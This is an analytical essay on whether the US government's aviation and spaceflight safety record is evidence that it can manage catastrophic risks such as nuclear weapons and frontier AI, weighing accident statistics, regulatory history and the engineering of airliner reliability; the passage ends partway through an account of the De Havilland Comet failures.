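# Is the US government's aerospace record a success in managing catastrophic risk? The comparison with nuclear weapons and with AI

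## The claim about aerospace and what would make it true

Aerospace covers the building and flying of aircraft, rockets and spacecraft. The US federal government has been involved in nearly all of it in the United States for about a century. It approves the designs of airliners, investigates crashes, sends astronauts into orbit, and buys bombers and missiles. Over the same century, flying on a US airline went from being new and dangerous to being one of the safest ways to travel. That makes aerospace an obvious example to cite against the claim that governments cannot manage dangerous technology. This claim is now common in arguments over frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

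An obvious objection is that a plane crash kills hundreds of people at worst, while a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions, so a government might be very good at preventing crashes but very bad at preventing nuclear war.

### The two arguments

Written out in steps, the argument from aerospace is short:

1. Flying was once very dangerous.
2. The US government oversaw it.
3. Flying became very safe.
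4. So the US government can manage dangerous technology.

The conclusion needs two more premises, which people who use the example tend to leave unstated. The first is that the oversight caused a good part of the safety, which might instead have come from better engines. The second is that dangerous technologies in general resemble aircraft in whatever respects made the oversight work.

The reply, which can go by the name of the scale objection, runs:

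1. Aerospace has never threatened a catastrophe.
2. A government's results with a technology that cannot cause a catastrophe tell us nothing about its likely results with one that can.
3. So the aerospace record is no evidence about technologies that threaten catastrophe.

This argument is valid, but "nothing" is a strong word. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether the US government could manage a technology capable of catastrophe. Suppose a government with that ability would have a 95% chance of making flying safe, and a government without it would have an 80% chance, because aviation is the easier job. Learning that flying became safe should then raise the estimate from 50% to about 54%. If flying had stayed dangerous, the estimate should have dropped to 20%. The figures are invented, but they show why success at an easier task is weak evidence of ability at a harder one, while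 failure would have been strong evidence against it. The two sides disagree about how likely a government without the wider ability would be to make flying safe. Someone who thinks this took rare skill, and so puts that chance at 30% instead of 80%, should end up at 76%.

Similar arguments to both have been published. On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect* contrasts AI companies with the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic controllers, whom it presents as managing their risks competently. The page uses aviation as a standard of seriousness to criticize the companies, not to prove that government can handle anything. On the other side, Tabarrok (2024) uses nuclear technology as the telling example in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He writes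 that governments regulated it strictly and still raced one another to build the most dangerous weapons in history. A commenter under the forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* doubts that civilization would reasonably handle any problem as "hard and tail-ended" as getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Catastrophe and tail risk

In this comparison, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least ten million people, and a single crash or launch failure is an accident. The deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. It would take about 17,000 accidents of that size to reach the threshold. No crash would come close even if the threshold were one million.

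US law defines global catastrophic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. The definition comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a Senate bill that died in the chamber, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Congress enacted its provisions that December as part of a much larger defense law, and they are now in the U.S. Code. *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of any event "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is a separate, narrower term for the possibility of human extinction. The Act's examples of threats include nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies, but aviation is not among them. The assessment that the Act calls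 for, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out for RAND, a research institute, covers six hazards, including nuclear war and AI but not aviation.

Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are very unlikely and far worse than the usual ones. The term comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where extreme outcomes are in the thin end, or tail. A technology can have a good safety record and still carry a terrible risk of this kind. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100 million people, its expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, yet there would be about a 95% chance of fifty years passing without a single death from that cause.

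Congress seems to have recognized the difficulty. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to list potential threats even when they are very unlikely, and to explain what limits the government's ability to assess them. Ben Garfinkel, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has observed that people concerned with existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyze. Airline accidents are relatively easy to analyze because there have been enough of them, over enough flights, to calculate how often they happen.

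### What "success" could mean

People who call aerospace a success may mean that few people die. Accident statistics can settle whether that is true if they are expressed as a rate, such as deaths per flight or per hour flown. The *If Anyone Builds It* website reports about one fatal accident a year over two decades in a system that carries more than three million passengers a day. These figures don't show who is responsible for the low number of accidents, and they represent airline flying far better than they represent test flights, military training or crewed space launches.

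A stronger reading of the claim is that fewer people die than would have died without the government. Death counts alone cannot establish this, because nobody can observe the same industry without its regulator. More useful evidence includes what happened before and after a rule came in, how countries with weaker oversight fared, and how much of the improvement came from technology that airlines would have bought anyway. There is good reason to suspect that private interest explains some of the improvement, because a crash mostly kills the airline's own customers and crew, and customers who are afraid of crashing don't buy tickets. An airline therefore has a motive to be safe even without inspections. The owner of a technology whose accidents mainly harm bystanders has much less of a motive.

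The same question about the baseline came up in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, which argued that governments neglect costs beyond their borders and beyond the next election. A reader asked whether the alternative was to entrust the problem to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms can be better than governments at weighing the future, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. For example, a retiring farmer who exhausts the soil in his last season gets less for the farm. This reasoning works for soil and fairly well for an airline's reputation, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because no fall in a firm's share price could match the harm of ten million deaths. A case against government oversight therefore has to show both that government incentives are poor and that firms would do better.

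The argument from aerospace needs the claim to have a third meaning, that the government acquired a competence which carries over to other technologies. This is the hardest meaning to show. Even a perfect airline record would not prove it, because the record would not show what the engineers and regulators did or whether the same steps are possible elsewhere. The evidence has to come from studies of engineering practice, accident investigations, and the government's results with technologies that could cause a catastrophe. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) asks why experts can know how reliable a jetliner is but not how reliable a nuclear reactor is. He answers that the methods that work for airliners are specific to airliners. Nancy Leveson is a safety engineer with a long record in aerospace, so her work is a good test of what carries over to another field. In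 *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she offers engineering advice on the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, but says that the overall solutions must combine the technical and the social.

A government may also have the skills to manage other catastrophic risks and not use them. If Tabarrok is right about incentives, a government will work hard on airline safety because crashes kill its own voters and make the news immediately. The same officials might give little attention to a danger that falls largely on foreigners or is thirty years away. Aviation also had decades of accidents to learn from, while nuclear weapons allowed far less practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* points out that Einstein was still warning President Roosevelt in 1939 that such bombs might be possible, and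 that it took little more than a decade to build enough of them for a handful of people to be able to destroy civilization.

### The government's four roles

"The government" in these arguments is several bodies doing quite different jobs.

The US government regulates civil flying through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. The FAA writes the safety rules, licenses pilots and airlines, and approves each aircraft design before the aircraft may carry passengers, a step called type certification. It also runs air traffic control, so it operates part of the system it regulates.

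The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates civil aviation accidents. It determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Its independence lets it say when the regulator was at fault. The *If Anyone Builds It* website praises accident reports of nearly two hundred pages, full of test data and employment histories. This is the kind of work the NTSB does, although the page gives the credit to air traffic controllers.

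NASA operates its own missions and has decided for itself whether its rockets were fit to carry a crew. The FAA licenses commercial launches, but not launches that NASA carries out for itself.

The armed forces choose, buy and operate their own weapons. They also clear their own aircraft as fit to fly and, for the most part, investigate their own accidents. The Department of Energy's laboratories design the nuclear warheads. Arguments about safety happen largely inside these institutions and can take a long time. *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US* describes how engineers at one of those laboratories, Sandia, led by Bob Peurifoy, spent two decades pressing decision makers about nuclear weapons safety. The case study is a forum post whose writer claims only lowish confidence in its lessons.

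The FAA and the NTSB mostly judge machines that other people build and fly, while NASA and the armed forces judge their own. The argument from aerospace rests mostly on airliners, where an outside regulator and an outside investigator both watch a private company. The nuclear arsenal never had that arrangement, so even a complete success with airliners would not show how the government behaves when it owns a dangerous technology and wants it for its own purposes. The same distinction applies to AI, where the government could end up regulating companies or owning a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a congressional commission's call for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

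The Act of 2022 involves most of these bodies in assessing global catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. Code, those who assess the risk must coordinate with the head of NASA, the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others. The law does not name the NTSB, but it allows additions to the list. Learning from accidents, as the NTSB does, is of limited use against an event that may happen only once.

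### Whether bombers and missiles count

Bombers and ballistic missiles are aerospace products, and they would deliver the weapons in a nuclear war. This counts against the scale objection, which is that aerospace has never threatened a catastrophe. Boeing built the 707 airliner, the B-52 bomber and the Minuteman missile. The Atlas rocket that put John Glenn into orbit in 1962 began as a missile to carry a nuclear warhead.

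The ambiguity of "aerospace" is a problem for both sides. If it means airliners, the safety claim is strongest but least relevant to catastrophe. If it includes missiles, the scale objection loses its first premise, but the government's record then includes nuclear near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Anyone who cites the missiles as evidence that government has handled world-ending machinery should also account for those near misses.

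One crash shows how much the assessment depends on where the line between aerospace and nuclear weapons is drawn. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, killing one of its seven crew. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Counted as an aviation accident, the crash is the loss of one aircraft and one life, which was fairly ordinary for military flying in that period, but it is a serious event in the history of nuclear weapons.

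"Safe" means something different for an airliner than for a nuclear missile. An airliner is safe when it works as its designers intended, but a nuclear missile that works as intended kills a great many people. Making the missile reliable therefore doesn't make it safe, and much of the danger depends on whether somebody decides to launch it.

The most workable way to divide the aerospace record from the nuclear record is to separate the vehicle from the weapon. The aerospace record then covers the safety results of US civil aviation, military aviation and spaceflight, where the government regulates or operates them. It includes bomber flights, and it counts the Thule crash as the loss of an aircraft. The nuclear record covers the warheads, the alert systems and the decision to use the weapons. The drawback is that this division makes the scale objection's first premise true partly by definition,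 so the comparison still has to include the nuclear record as a second test of the same government.

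## What the accident statistics show, and how much is the government's doing

The US government began publishing safety figures for commercial flying in 1927, according to *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers*, a page from the airline trade association Airlines for America. A commonly repeated count for 1929 is 51 fatal commercial accidents, or about one for every million miles flown. doc.surf's *Aviation safety* lists 24 fatal accidents for that year but the same rate per mile, so the two counts probably cover different kinds of flying. US airlines flew about 7.5 billion miles in 2010 and had one fatal accident. At the 1929 rate, they would have had about 7,500.

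The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* contains a more consistent series, which starts in 1960 and includes charter and cargo flights:

| Year | Fatal accidents | Per 100 million miles | Per 100,000 departures | Per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 17 | 1.504 | no data | no data |
| 1970 | 8 | 0.298 | no data | 0.124 |
| 1980 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
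| 1990 | 6 | 0.121 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| 2000 | 3 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 2010 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

A single year's figures are a poor measure of how safe flying is. One person died in 1980 and 526 died in 1985, so the death rate per mile rose more than four hundredfold in five years, although flying had not become four hundred times as dangerous. Figures pooled over several years are more reliable. From 2006 to 2010 there was one fatal accident for every 4.9 billion miles, compared with one for every 66 million in 1960, so the rate fell by a factor of about 74.

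The rate then fell further. The NTSB counted 71 fatal accidents among US passenger and cargo airlines in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–2017, according to the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB put the rate for the later period at one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours. Airlines for America's figures show two fatal accidents on scheduled US airlines between 2010 and 2021, each of which killed one person. In 2024 nobody died in an accident involving a scheduled US airline, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*.

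Airline accidents are so rare that a single one can determine whether the FAA meets its safety goal. The goal, given in *Aviation Safety*, is to stay below 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board, which allows about 48 deaths a year at three million passengers a day. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Performance Plan* gives the result for fiscal 2024 as 0.0. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The 64 deaths on the airliner alone were more than the goal allows in a year. The latest tables in the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* stop at 2024, so they do not include that accident.

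### What to divide by

An accident rate depends on how the amount of flying is measured. In one year's NTSB figures, cited in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero*, commuter airlines had 2.3 times as many accidents per departure as the large airlines, but eight times as many per flight hour. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because the large airlines' flights were longer. The rates imply that an average commuter flight lasted about 33 minutes and an average large-airline flight nearly two hours.

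Departures are usually the better denominator for airliners, because most of the danger is near the ground, so a flight that is twice as long is much less than twice as dangerous. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) estimates that landing takes up about 1% of a typical flight but accounted for 35% of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, while cruise takes up 57% and accounted for 10%.

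Rates per mile therefore exaggerate progress when flights get longer. The average US airline flight grew from 534 miles in 1980 to 788 miles in 2010. Between those two years, the rate of all accidents fell by 43% per mile but by only 16% per departure. The fall per departure looks small partly because the NTSB counts any flight on which someone is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged as an accident, so a broken leg in turbulence can qualify. The share of accidents that killed anyone fell much more, from 12.5% in 1983–2000 to 4.1% in 2001–2017.

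Travelers probably care most about deaths per passenger. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 1.8 million carried in the 1990s and one for every 27 million in the five years to 2024, according to Cirium's *Flying safer than ever*. Higgins's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* puts a US airline passenger's risk of dying below one in 98 million.

The death toll also depends on which accidents a source counts. Boeing counts 67 deaths on board worldwide in 2025, while the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 420. Boeing includes only larger jets, and it excludes those built in China and the former Soviet Union, as well as accidents that an official study group has not yet categorized. The last exclusion leaves out Air India 171, which killed 241 people on board.

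### Private, military and space flying

The airline record is by far the best part of the aerospace record. General aviation covers civil flying other than airline, commuter and charter flights, and much of it is private. According to the National Safety Council, it had 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, and 300 people on board died. That fatal accident rate is about 120 times the recent airline rate and nearly four times the airline rate in 1965.

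Private flying is getting safer too. The FAA aims to keep the general aviation rate at or below 0.91. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), which brings together government and industry, estimated a rate of 0.60 for fiscal 2025 up to mid-August in its *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2025* (2025). Its *FlySafe Flyer Winter 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 0.47 for fiscal 2026, but that covers only three and a half months.

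The safety gap between airlines and other flying used to be small. *GROWING SAFER*, a newspaper article of May 1930, reported one death per 500,000 miles of US commercial flying and one per 200,000 miles of joyriding, sport and air taxi work, a rate two and a half times as high. The measures then and now are different, but the gap between airlines and private pilots has clearly grown much wider under the same federal regulator.

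The armed forces count "Class A" mishaps, which are accidents that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft, or cause at least a few million dollars in damage. According to figures the Pentagon gave Congress, there were about two per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2024, a rate roughly 50% higher than in 2020. This rate includes non-fatal accidents, so it isn't directly comparable with the airline figure. A national commission on military aviation safety found that accidents outside combat killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft between 2013 and 2018, a period in which scheduled US airlines had one death. Military pilots fly low, at night and in close formation, so they shouldn't be expected to match an airline's safety record, but it is hard to call a rising accident rate a success.

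Human spaceflight is the most dangerous of all. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Two of them, or about one in 68, ended in fatal accidents, which killed 14 people in total. At that rate, US airlines would have lost nearly 400 aircraft a day in 2010. Crews have made too few flights on the newer capsules to establish a useful current rate.

### Deaths outside the aircraft

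People killed on the ground in aviation accidents did not choose to fly and gained nothing from the flight. They resemble the victims of a nuclear war more than anyone else killed in aviation does, so their deaths deserve more weight in the comparison than their number alone would justify.

From 1959 to 2025, accidents to the jets that Boeing tracks killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others, including people on the ground and in other aircraft. Those others were only about 4% of the dead. Cargo flight accidents killed more people outside the plane (398) than on board (289), since a freighter carries only a few crew but can still crash into a neighborhood. In November 2025, a UPS freighter lost an engine on takeoff from Louisville and crashed, killing its crew of three and 11 other people. The Flight Safety Foundation found that airliner accidents worldwide killed 33 people on the ground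 that year, compared with an average of 2.2 a year from 2020 to 2024.

The tables omit the largest loss of life among bystanders. For 2001, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics counts the people who died aboard the aircraft hijacked on September 11, but not the roughly 2,700 who died on the ground. That is more than twice the number of bystanders who died in all the accidents on Boeing's list since 1959. Boeing excludes hostile acts, and the NTSB includes intentional acts in its counts but not in its rates. These choices make sense for studying accidents, but less sense for judging how much harm a technology can do to bystanders, because airliners did their worst harm when hijackers used them as weapons.

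### Would flying have become safe anyway?

There are no official US safety statistics for airlines before federal oversight, so they cannot be used to compare safety before and after it. Federal licensing of pilots and aircraft began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, a year before the government began publishing safety statistics.

The next best test is to compare the United States with other countries. In 2025 North America had 1.68 accidents per million flights, Europe 1.30 and the Asia-Pacific region 0.91, according to figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, reported in UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. From 2016 to 2025, Boeing counts eight fatal accidents among airlines from North America, Central America and the Caribbean, which killed 183 people on board, and eight among airlines from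 Europe and the North Atlantic, which killed 21. Boeing's regions mix rich and poor countries, and eight accidents are too few to rank the regions, but neither set of figures suggests that the United States is unusually safe.

That weakens the idea that the US government is unusually capable, but not the idea that governments in general can do this job. European and Asian governments also regulate their airlines, to shared international standards, and no rich country has tried leaving its airlines unregulated.

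The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency behind those standards, audits how well each country oversees safety. The average score worldwide was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. African airlines, many of them from countries with low scores, had 7.86 accidents per million flights that year, IATA (2026) reports. Weak oversight probably contributes, but so do poorer airports and an older fleet. The FAA also complicates comparisons between countries by putting pressure on foreign regulators. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico over 28 deficiencies in oversight, according to Mexico Business News' *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025*. A downgrade stops a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States.

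Better aircraft are the main rival explanation. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the newest generation of jets at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the rate for the generation before. Airbus has an interest in crediting the jets because it sells them, but it also credits regulation, training and safety culture. The effects of jets and government are hard to separate because Congress created the FAA in August 1958 and US airlines began flying jets that autumn. The fatal accident rate per mile then fell by about 80% in the 1960s, and there is no way to divide the credit using the totals alone.

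Ground-proximity warning has the same problem on a smaller scale. Donald Bateman, an engineer at a private company, developed the device, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into the ground. The FAA required it on large airliners after a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, so airlines that would have waited had to install it too.

Airlines also police themselves to some extent through their trade association, IATA, which runs a safety audit for its members. Members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 3.09 for other airlines. The audit may not explain all of that difference, because careful airlines are more likely to join and governments regulate the members too. Insurers reward safety by charging risky airlines more, but they are less help with extreme losses. After September 11 they canceled much of their cover for war and terrorism, and the federal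 government provided it instead. Pilots' unions press for rest rules and help run the programs in which crews report their own mistakes without punishment.

Simple before-and-after comparisons of individual rules are also unreliable. Federal rules have usually followed crashes, as AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* explains, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever the government does. In 1997, the FAA moved commuter aircraft with ten or more seats onto the stricter airline rules, which might have provided a cleaner test. But the change also moved those aircraft into the airline statistics, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that this makes earlier and later figures hard to compare.

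Federal rules probably did a good deal to reduce accidents, mostly by making every airline adopt what the better ones were already doing, but nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of the improvement is due to them.

### The 1978 experiment

Congress ran one large experiment on the airline industry in 1978, when it ended federal control of fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. Many people worried that airlines competing on price would skimp on safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1992) addresses the fear that the good safety record of US jet airlines had depended on the old economic regulation.

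Nancy Rose, then an economist at MIT, computed the trend in accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and extended it past deregulation. The rates for 1978 to 1986 were close to the trend or slightly below it, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors deregulation. The article also reports a study of deaths per passenger mile from 1964 to 1986 that found no harm to safety from deregulation.

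Fatal accidents were so few that both studies could have missed a modest effect, and extending a trend assumes that safety would otherwise have kept improving at the same pace. More importantly, the studies isolate the effect of price controls, not safety rules. Their results fit both a market advocate's view that competition doesn't erode safety and an FAA defender's view that the safety rules held up when profits came under pressure.

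### The case against the FAA

Zinsmeister (2025), in *Incremental reform failed. Bring on the teardowns*, thinks the FAA deserves very little credit. He was chief domestic policy adviser in the White House from 2006 to 2009 and tried to reform the agency. He describes control towers with floppy disks and vacuum tubes, where controllers keep aircraft apart by talking to pilots over scratchy radios, decades after computers could have done it automatically. He blames bureaucracy and lobbying by unions, airlines and private plane owners. He argues that money is not the problem, since the FAA's budget rose from $14 billion in 2008 to $27 billion in 2025. He credits the skill of pilots and controllers, with some luck, for preventing disasters. In February 2025, for example, a pilot about to land in Chicago pulled up just in time to miss a private jet crossing the runway.

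He is right about much of the equipment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the FAA had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable. The budget comparison is weaker, because inflation accounts for about half of the increase. Close calls are fair evidence of whether the margin of safety is shrinking, since deaths are now too rare to show this quickly.

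But crediting the staff also gives the government some credit, because the controllers in FAA towers are mostly federal employees whom the FAA trains, and the pilots hold licenses that the FAA grants. In 1997 the agency also joined with NASA, airlines and labor groups in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members share data to find hazards before they cause a crash, as Higgins describes. Fatal accidents per departure were two-thirds lower in 2002–2010 than in 1990–1996. The team does not deserve all the credit for that drop, because airlines were buying newer jets in the same period. Zinsmeister could still answer that modern equipment would have made the record better, and he may well be right. His evidence shows that the FAA is slow to modernize, which is a serious fault in a regulator of any technology that changes quickly.

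### What counting can establish

By the end of 2025, the jets in Boeing's data had made 998 million departures and had 645 fatal accidents, or about one for every 1.5 million flights. With that much flying, analysts do not need a theory of why aircraft crash to measure the risk of a fatal accident directly, compare generations of jets, or find that landing is far more dangerous than cruising.

Past accident counts can't be used to estimate the chance of a kind of event that has never happened. On September 10, 2001, the published accident tables would have given a fairly good estimate of how often airliners run off runways, but not of the chance that hijackers would fly airliners into skyscrapers. Estimating that chance required intelligence about terrorist groups and an argument about what they might do, and the result would have been rough and easy to dispute. Estimates of the chance of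 a nuclear war have to start from the same kind of argument rather than from airline safety records.

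## Why airliners became reliable, and whether the method works for other technologies

When the FAA certifies a new aircraft design, it is in effect predicting that the design will almost never fail, even though the aircraft has no record in passenger service to judge by. Most of these predictions have come true. Downer calls this the aviation paradox because he thinks nobody should be able to make such predictions. He attributes their success to conditions that airliners meet and nuclear reactors do not.

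### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA expects any system whose failure could bring down an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains where the number came from. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If aircraft systems caused 10% of them, that was four per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted a lower rate, so they set a target of one per 10 million hours for all the systems together. They then assumed that about 100 possible failures could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft. Dividing the target equally among those failures gives one per billion hours for each, as the International Federation of Airworthiness sets out.

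The billion-hour figure therefore applies to one kind of failure, and the allowance for the whole aircraft is a hundred times larger. The 10% and the 100 are both round guesses, so the standard is a sensible way to divide a target rather than a finding about aircraft.

No manufacturer could demonstrate this reliability by testing. A single test system would have to run for a billion hours, or over 114,000 years, without failing. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 114 years, and a system with a worse failure rate could pass by luck. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure.

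### Multiplying the odds

Engineers get around this with redundancy, which means giving a system extra parts that can do the work if one fails. The mathematician John von Neumann set out the principle in 1956, when he was trying to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer, which could make the whole system more reliable than any of its parts.

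Redundancy also lets engineers claim a reliability that they could never measure. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives an example of two parts, either of which can do the job alone. Each has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. The pair is ten thousand times as reliable as either part. A laboratory can measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 fairly easily, and the multiplication does the rest.

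The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. When one cause disables several parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and even a small share of these can account for most of the risk. Suppose that one in a hundred of each part's failures has a cause that also disables the other part. The chance of losing both is then at least 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is a hundred times worse than the original answer. Adding a third identical part hardly helps if the shared cause disables that one too. The chance of losing all three would still be about one in a million, compared with one in a trillion if the parts were independent.

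In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean when it flew into volcanic ash that clogged them. The aircraft could fly on one engine, and the industry thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The crew glided down out of the ash cloud, restarted the engines and landed safely in Jakarta.

Physically separate backups can still fail together. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces, even though each had its own pumps and fluid. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half of the people on board survived the crash landing. In 1996 Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket carried two guidance computers so that one could back up the other,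 but both ran the same software. The software produced a number too large for either computer to handle, both failed, and the rocket broke apart less than a minute into its flight.

Redundancy also needs a mechanism to notice a failure and switch to the backup. A designer who duplicates this mechanism needs another one to choose between the copies, so at some point a single element has to work. Backups can also fail unnoticed while they are idle. In 1995 the FAA criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because its rarely used second slide could fail silently, leaving the aircraft one more failure away from disaster.

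The FAA doesn't rely only on multiplying failure probabilities. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers should assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and the aircraft must still be able to land safely. They must also assume further failures on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. This rule protects against badly estimated failure rates, since a designer can't argue that a part is too reliable to need a backup. It helps less with failures that share a cause, because the designer still has to decide which failures could plausibly happen together. A later revision, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying assumptions and data sources, but designers can only justify excluding a cause, such as volcanic ash, if someone has thought of it.

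### What the tests leave out

Engineers could measure how often two parts fail together by testing them as a pair, but that would again take thousands of years. They have to model the connection between the failures instead, and Downer argues that no model or test can be good enough. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those ways.

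In one of his examples, engineers test a running engine by firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire, and how fast. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

Some scholars of engineering think philosophers make too much of this. Walter Vincenti described engineering as a search for what is useful, not what is true, and Edward Constant pointed out that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most technology, but thinks extreme reliability is different, because claiming that something will run for a billion hours amounts to claiming near certainty. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he calls the difficulty a "march of nines". Engineers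 who want a system to work 99.99% of the time must understand whatever might go wrong once in 10,000 hours. For 99.999%, they must understand whatever might go wrong once in 100,000 hours, which is stranger and harder to imagine. When the target is a billion hours, an odd combination of humidity, wear and a manufacturing flaw can determine whether the system meets it.

This answer persuasively explains why a calculation can't prove a one-in-a-billion claim. The calculation can still be useful, because an engineer who works through the possible failures may find a serious one and remove it, even if the final number is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

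### Did the predictions come true?

Downer says that service data have confirmed the FAA's predictions for most modern airliners. That is right for whole aircraft, but harder to establish for individual systems. According to Boeing, the world's larger Western-built jets flew 1.969 billion hours from 1959 to 2025. If they had all carried the same system, and it failed on average once in a billion hours, it would have failed about twice in that time. No single model has flown enough hours to test for such a low failure rate in one of its own systems.

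The target of one accident per 10 million hours for all systems combined is easier to check. From 1994 to 2003, Boeing counted 186 jets destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair. Investigators had settled on a primary cause for 136 of them, and in 19 cases it was the airplane. Jets made about 169 million flights in that decade, averaging a little under two hours each, or more than 300 million flight hours in total. The airplane therefore caused one loss about every 16 million hours, or every 12 million if the unexplained losses had the same mix of causes. Some of these accidents killed nobody, and some would have involved the structure rather than a system, so the industry seems to have done slightly better than its target.

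Downer's account is about why the machines rarely fail, which is only part of why flying is safe. The same figures show that investigators blamed the flight crew for 84 of the 136 losses, more than four times as many as they blamed on the airplane. *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* credits the improvement since the late 1950s partly to better weather forecasting, navigational aids, air traffic control, training and maintenance.

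### Learning one design very well

His solution to the paradox is that the FAA really judges a new aircraft's reliability by how earlier aircraft have performed, although its paperwork looks as if it predicts reliability from tests and models. Once the FAA is satisfied that the changes in the new aircraft will do no harm, it expects similar results.

This works only if new aircraft closely resemble old ones. Downer uses the term "design stability" for the industry's reluctance to depart from proven designs. Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, agree that long-range airliners changed only incrementally in fifty years, remaining tubes with swept wings, made mostly of aluminum. Airliners have burned more fuel as a result. Computerized flight controls and lightweight composite materials were both expected to save large amounts of fuel, but manufacturers didn't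 adopt them until the armed forces had used them for decades.

That delay matters to the argument about government because some of the experience that made airliners safe came from unsafe government aircraft. Downer describes military aviation as an unofficial test program for airliners, since air forces accept much greater risks in exchange for an advantage in combat. Anyone who counts the civil record as a federal success should probably count the military crashes too.

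The old designs became reliable because engineers investigated each failure and improved the design step by step, a method Constant called recursive practice. The method depends on service experience (data from actual use rather than tests and models) because the most obscure faults appear only after a great many flights. It also depends on design stability, since a lesson about a particular joint is of little use if the next aircraft doesn't have one.

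The standard example is the De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, after only about 1,290 and 900 flights. De Havilland had pressurized a test section of the cabin some 16,000 times without it failing. But the company had first checked the section's strength at much higher pressure, which accidentally toughened the metal around the openings. The Comets that carried passengers had not been toughened this way. Investigators submerged a whole Comet in a tank of water and pressurized it repeatedly until the cabin split at the corner of a window. Stress concentrated at the corners of the nearly square openings had cracked the metal.

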